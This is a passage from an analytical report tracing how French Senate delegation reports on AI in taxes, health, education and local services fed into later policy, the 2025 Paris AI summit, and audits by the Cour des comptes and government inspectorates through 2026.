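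*ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) keeps to the promised division of labour. It begins with the technology, from the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which established the name "artificial intelligence", to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It explains how a model cuts text into pieces, turns them into numbers and uses the context to interpret them. It then follows the industry from silicon and microprocessors to finished applications, and considers what American dominance of the industry means for French sovereignty. It gives about two pages each to health care and education, subjects to which the delegation devoted a whole volume each.

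The last third of the study is about governance. The rapporteurs found French AI policy half-hearted and slow to start. They compared it with the policies of six other EU countries, including Germany, Spain and Estonia, then discussed the AI Act and regulation elsewhere in the world. The delegation's tax and health reports have no comparison on that scale, though one could have helped a ministry decide how to organise its own AI work.

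In their OPECST report, Sabatou and colleagues also spend about ten pages on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and the possibility that it could threaten humanity's survival. The delegation's tax and health reports had left out this danger. Sabatou and colleagues distinguish pessimists who want a moratorium, moderates who think prevention can manage the threat, and optimists who see no such threat.

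They think general AI is possible but not certain, and that an existential catastrophe is therefore even less likely. This reasoning is sound, since a catastrophe that depends on general AI cannot be more probable than general AI itself, but it does not show that the probability is low enough to neglect. Governments take precautions against many unlikely disasters, and nobody would survive this one to learn from the mistake. The moderates' case for prevention does not depend on catastrophe being likely.

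### Two reports on local services

The delegation sometimes worked with others. On 7 March 2024, it took part in a joint Senate event on women and AI, whose proceedings were published as report no. 607. Later that month, it and OPECST jointly heard Aghion and Bouverot.

It did not do so on local services. Four weeks after Gacquerre and Michau's volume came out, the Senate's delegation for local government published report no. 447 on nearly the same subject. Local authorities without staff able to run an AI project probably had no one free to compare the two reports. A joint report would have served them better and carried the authority of both delegations.

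### The Paris summit

The AI Action Summit of February 2025 brought heads of state and government, company directors, researchers, campaign groups and artists to Paris. It was the period's best opportunity for a French parliamentary body to influence international AI policy. OPECST prepared for it by publishing a study ten weeks in advance, in which five of the 18 recommendations concerned the summit. A week before the summit, the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee held a round table with President Macron's special envoy, who had helped prepare the event. The committee later questioned Clara Chappaz, the minister responsible for AI, about the results.

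The delegation's timing was much less useful, because its volumes on local services and the environment came out two and nine days after the summit closed, too late for anyone preparing the event to read them in published form. Both subjects were close to the summit's agenda, though. The final declaration called for inclusive and sustainable AI. France, China and India signed it, but the United States and Britain declined. France and two United Nations agencies launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, and a new foundation, Current AI, received an initial $400 million for AI in the public interest. Extreme risks were less prominent in Paris than at the first summit in the series, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023 with safety as its theme.

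The tax, health and education volumes were available in time for the Paris summit. Lavarde believed that people in government knew of the series. On 21 May 2024, she told the delegation that a speaker at an AI conference had cited the tax report that morning, and that she had been invited to an AI event at the Élysée, the president's office, the same day. She offered the invitation as proof that the delegation's work was known. It suggests that the president's staff knew of the delegation, but it is weak evidence that the delegation had a part in planning the summit nine months later.

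## What government, press and later reports took up, 2024 to 2026

Lavarde's invitation to the Élysée was not an attributed use of the reports, and the few known examples come from outside government.

### Who cited the reports

A few general web searches found no ministerial statement or national newspaper article that named any of the reports. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the searches did not cover ministers' answers to written questions, the record of Senate debates or newspaper archives.

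Most of the coverage found concerned the education report. Gérard (2024), in *Intelligence artificielle*, summarised it at length for Public Sénat, the Senate's television channel, on the day it came out, 30 October 2024. Gérard reported that senators Christian Bruyen and Bernard Fialaire wanted guidelines and training for teachers, independent evaluation of classroom tools, an observatory of AI in schools, and AI as a sixth subject area in Pix, the national certificate of digital skills. The article quoted only the senators, so it does not show how the ministry or the teaching unions reacted. The Normandy education authority put a copy of the article on its website. Ludomag, an education trade site, also wrote up the report and called it exhaustive.

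Fifteen months later, both senators were due to speak about their report at *L'IA au service des apprentissages* (2026), a half-day conference run by the national association for research and technology (ANRT). The programme for 3 February 2026 names the report and gives its rapporteurs the half-hour before the first round table. This is the clearest attributed use so far, although the senators were to present their own work, and the only follow-up to the series that the searches found.

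Members of parliament had several chances to raise the reports with Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs. When the economic affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale heard her in January 2026, one questioner doubted that the national strategy was credible when France had mobilised only €2.5 billion of public money since 2018, and raised public procurement as a way to secure digital sovereignty. On 20 May she appeared with David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, before an Assemblée nationale inquiry into France's dependence on foreign digital technology. The delegation's reports, which dealt with AI in settings such as tax offices and classrooms, had less to offer on these subjects than the AI Commission's plan or OPECST's study.

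The later use of OPECST's study is better documented. An Assemblée nationale paper on the carbon cost of AI refers readers to it as an important work of synthesis, and OPECST mentioned it when opening a public hearing on new developments in AI during the 2025–26 session. The Senate also continued to produce AI reports through other bodies. In April 2026, its delegation for businesses published *L'entreprise 5.0*, a report on AI and companies by Michallet and Garnier (2026).

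### The recommendations by field

The table follows nine of the delegation's recommendations into policy. None of the later developments is a known attributed use.

| Field | Recommendation | Later development | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and benefits | DGFiP as lead agency for AI at the finance ministry | None found | No action found |
| Taxes and benefits | AI coding assistants for state programmers | Administrations reported gains from AI in coding by April 2026 | Matching measure |
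| Health | Lasting funding for AI tools | An aim of the health ministry's strategy, November 2025 | Matching measure |
| Health | Sovereign cloud for health data | The health data platform chose a French provider | Matching measure |
| Health | New occupation of health AI operator | None found | No action found |
| Education | Usage framework for teachers | Education ministry framework, June 2025 | Matching measure |
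| Local services | Pooled AI staff and budgets | None found | No action found |
| Environment | Energy-efficient AI in local services | A reference guide that already existed | No new action found |
| All public services | Secure general-purpose assistant | A trial capped at 10,000 testers, April 2026 | Matching measure, incomplete |

Health has the closest matches, but they are weak evidence that the delegation's reports influenced policy. The Ministère de la Santé's *Stratégie intelligence artificielle et données de santé* (2025) covers 2025 to 2028. Its fourth aim is a lasting economic framework, with funding, pricing and reimbursement suited to AI. In May 2024, Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon had asked for pricing that would keep funding AI tools after the initial investment. They had also proposed a dedicated hospital fund, which the ministry's aim does not in itself create.

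For the strategy, the Ministère de la Santé drew on a public consultation held between July and September 2025, which a working group of more than 70 participants had prepared. According to the legal department of AP-HP, the Paris public hospital group, the strategy also builds on Marchand-Arvier's 2023 report on health data. The senators had relied on that report too, so the resemblance may come from the common source.

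Microsoft had hosted the health data platform since 2019, which worried critics because American law can oblige American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. The senators wanted France to speed up its move to a secure sovereign cloud, which they reported in 2024 was already under way and unlikely to finish before the end of 2025. During the 2025–26 session, Cyrielle Chatelain, rapporteur of the Assemblée nationale inquiry, asked Hela Ghariani, who spoke for the platform, why it had chosen a French provider. The senators had at most added some pressure to an existing project.

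Senators Bruyen and Fialaire complained in *IA et éducation* (Sénat, 2024) that teachers had no clear guidance on whether pupils could use AI for homework or exams, or on its place in marking. The education ministry published a usage framework in June 2025. It had already told them that it was preparing a guide to digital tools, with examples involving AI, for the 2024–25 school year, so the framework too might have appeared without their report.

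Their stronger evidence was the low use of five AI services that the ministry had already paid for, to help children in the early years of primary school with French and mathematics. The ministry estimated that 53,000 teachers and 1.3 million pupils could use them. In the spring and summer of 2024, the most popular service had 25,428 licences in use and none of the others had more than 6,500. Bruyen and Fialaire blamed teachers' lack of time and a widespread prejudice against digital technology in schools, and they wanted teachers to try the tools in real conditions.

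A later report by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a government advisory body, makes 11 recommendations, the first of which is a national training programme for teachers (the report is available on Vie publique). In November 2025, the Cour des comptes, France's Court of Auditors, concluded in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* that essential work on AI in schools and universities still had to be designed and carried out.

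Local government had moved less. Gacquerre and Michau, in *IA, territoires et proximité*, had proposed that small authorities share budgets and specialists to deal with software suppliers on more equal terms. They also wanted contracts to make authorities co-owners of the data their contractors collect. In April 2026, three government inspectorates (for finance, administration and social affairs) reported on the whole public sector in *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026). The report found that 90% of the largest urban authorities were working on AI, while 73% of communes with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants had no AI project. The inspectors proposed model contract clauses to protect a public buyer's data and its freedom to change supplier. This resembles the senators' idea about contracts, but it is still a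 proposal.

Two entries in the table are particularly loose matches. The tax report had criticised a ban on coding assistants. The inspectors reported that AI had saved programmers time, but their summary did not report that the ban had been lifted. On the environment, Gacquerre and Michau asked local authorities to avoid oversized AI tools and pointed them to a national guide to frugal AI, so they were promoting an existing state policy.

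### An assistant for every public servant

The general-purpose assistant is the easiest recommendation to trace. The AI Commission wanted every public servant to have access to one from the summer of 2024, and Rambaud and Vermeillet backed the proposal.

By February 2025, Dinum's Albert could search and summarise official sources and draft text. It was open to public services, including local authorities, but not to the public. Gacquerre and Michau thought wider use would make answers to residents more consistent and help Dinum improve later versions.

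Albert did not become the common assistant. By April 2026, ministries had developed their own general tools, including GenIAl, MIrAI and PIAG, for tasks such as summarising and translating. Dinum was testing Assistant IA, with a limit of 10,000 testers. Nearly two years after the Commission's deadline for a common assistant, Letier and colleagues recommended one again, making secure general-purpose AI for all public servants the first of their 13 proposals.

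Staff had not waited for the secure system. The inspectors thought that up to 40% of public servants might be using AI tools without permission. Their figure comes from a September 2025 study of local authorities by a union of senior local officials, so it may not hold for ministries. If it is even roughly right, the risk to confidential data that made Rambaud and Vermeillet insist on a secure system remains, and because of the delay it now arises where managers cannot see it.

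A lack of money is a likely reason for the delay. Between 2023 and 2025, Dinum committed €8.7 million to AI, the ministries €26.2 million and France Travail, the public employment service, €18.7 million, for a total of €53.6 million. The Commission had wanted €5.5 billion over five years for the budget item that included the assistant, about 60 times as much per year. That item covered digital public services in general, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large for scope alone to explain.

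If Dinum now gave every public servant access, the idea could have come from the Commission, which had the government's mandate and set a date. It could also have come from the inspectors, or from Dinum's own plans, since work on Albert had begun before the Commission or the senators reported. Rambaud and Vermeillet could have influenced the decision too, but they had endorsed the Commission's text without changing it, so the result would look the same whether the idea came from them or from the Commission.

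The inspectors' call for sovereign systems for sensitive uses is close to a more distinctive feature of the tax report, in which the two senators set stricter rules for sensitive data than for general office work. But the distinction is an ordinary security precaution, and the inspectors could easily have arrived at it without the report.

### Three audits of AI in the administration

The auditors' findings are a useful test of the tax report's diagnosis, whether or not they had read the report. The first audit, the Cour des comptes' *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024), examined the finance ministry's use of AI from 2018 to 2023. The Court approved the text on 18 July 2024, after the officials concerned had commented on it, and published it in October. Much of its work must have overlapped with the senators' inquiry, so where the two agree, they probably saw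 the same things independently.

The Court counted 35 AI systems in eight directorates, at a total cost of €66 million since 2015. The DGFiP and the state's financial IT agency had half the systems and accounted for 95% of the development spending. The Treasury and budget directorates had no AI projects. If the Court counted costs the same way the senators did, the €24 million swimming-pool project made up more than a third of the total.

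The Court's figure of 35 seems to conflict with the senators' account of an administration that barely used AI, largely because the two define AI differently. The Court included data mining, most of which Rambaud and Vermeillet did not regard as AI. The senators' stricter definition is more useful for judging how modern the tools are, but the Court's is better for adding up what the tools cost and save.

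The Court's evidence on savings both supports and weakens the tax report. Only five of the 35 systems were meant to reduce spending. From 2022 they saved just over €20 million a year, less than half of the €46.6 million expected. The Court put the gap down to incomplete monitoring and sometimes optimistic assumptions. Like the senators, it wanted the ministry to be more open about where productivity gains went. But it found that most systems improved results at the same cost, and that some created more work by finding more irregularities for staff to pursue. Rambaud and Vermeillet had predicted that effect for customs searches but did not allow for it when they demanded budget savings.

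The senators had suggested the DGFiP as lead agency, but the Court wanted a new steering body for the whole ministry, with staff from its central digital service and the directorates. The Court's proposal fits its findings better, because the DGFiP already had most of the money and expertise, and the directorates in difficulty had neither.

The Court was also more thorough than the senators about human control. It rated the ministry's AI systems two out of five for trustworthiness and suggested a charter to guarantee human primacy, a principle the senators had also adopted. But it also named automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement.

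A year later, in November 2025, the Cour des comptes published a broader report on national AI policy. It praised French research and the growth of AI companies but called the results in public administration very disappointing and found that the government had not made this area a priority. The state had planned to spend €1.1 billion on its AI strategy between 2023 and 2025, a third less than first announced, but had used only 35% of the money by 30 June 2025. The last of the Court's ten recommendations was to speed up the use of AI in government through procurement, incentives and training.

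That broadly confirms what Rambaud and Vermeillet had said about timid experiments, and suggests that their report had little effect in the 19 months that followed. The Court did classify the proposals of an earlier report, the Villani report of March 2018, by whether the government had acted on them. The government had based its first AI strategy on that report. But the summary of the Court's findings does not mention the delegation.

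Nor do the summary and proposals of the April 2026 inspection, although they have a good deal in common with the tax report. Letier and colleagues wanted administrations to share computing infrastructure and data, and the state to train its staff at every level. The senators wanted lower spending, while the inspectors also counted time, quality, fewer errors and better working conditions as gains. In one of the inspectors' examples, staff answering comments on a public feedback service cut the average response time from 19 days to three with the help of AI. In another, a chatbot in the town of Plaisir, west of Paris, reduced the share of lost calls from 55% to 8%. Neither result shows whether the administration spent less.

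The senators and the inspectors differed most on experiments. In 2024, Rambaud and Vermeillet encouraged small teams to test their ideas and wrote that it did not matter if a trial failed. Two years later, Dinum's incomplete list included more than 140 AI products, and the number of projects per ministry ranged from none to 74. The inspectors warned of a "graveyard of proofs of concept" and wanted projects to start from the work staff actually do. The senators' advice suited an administration that had hardly begun using AI, but by 2026 the state had plenty of experiments and struggled to turn them into services that everyone could use.
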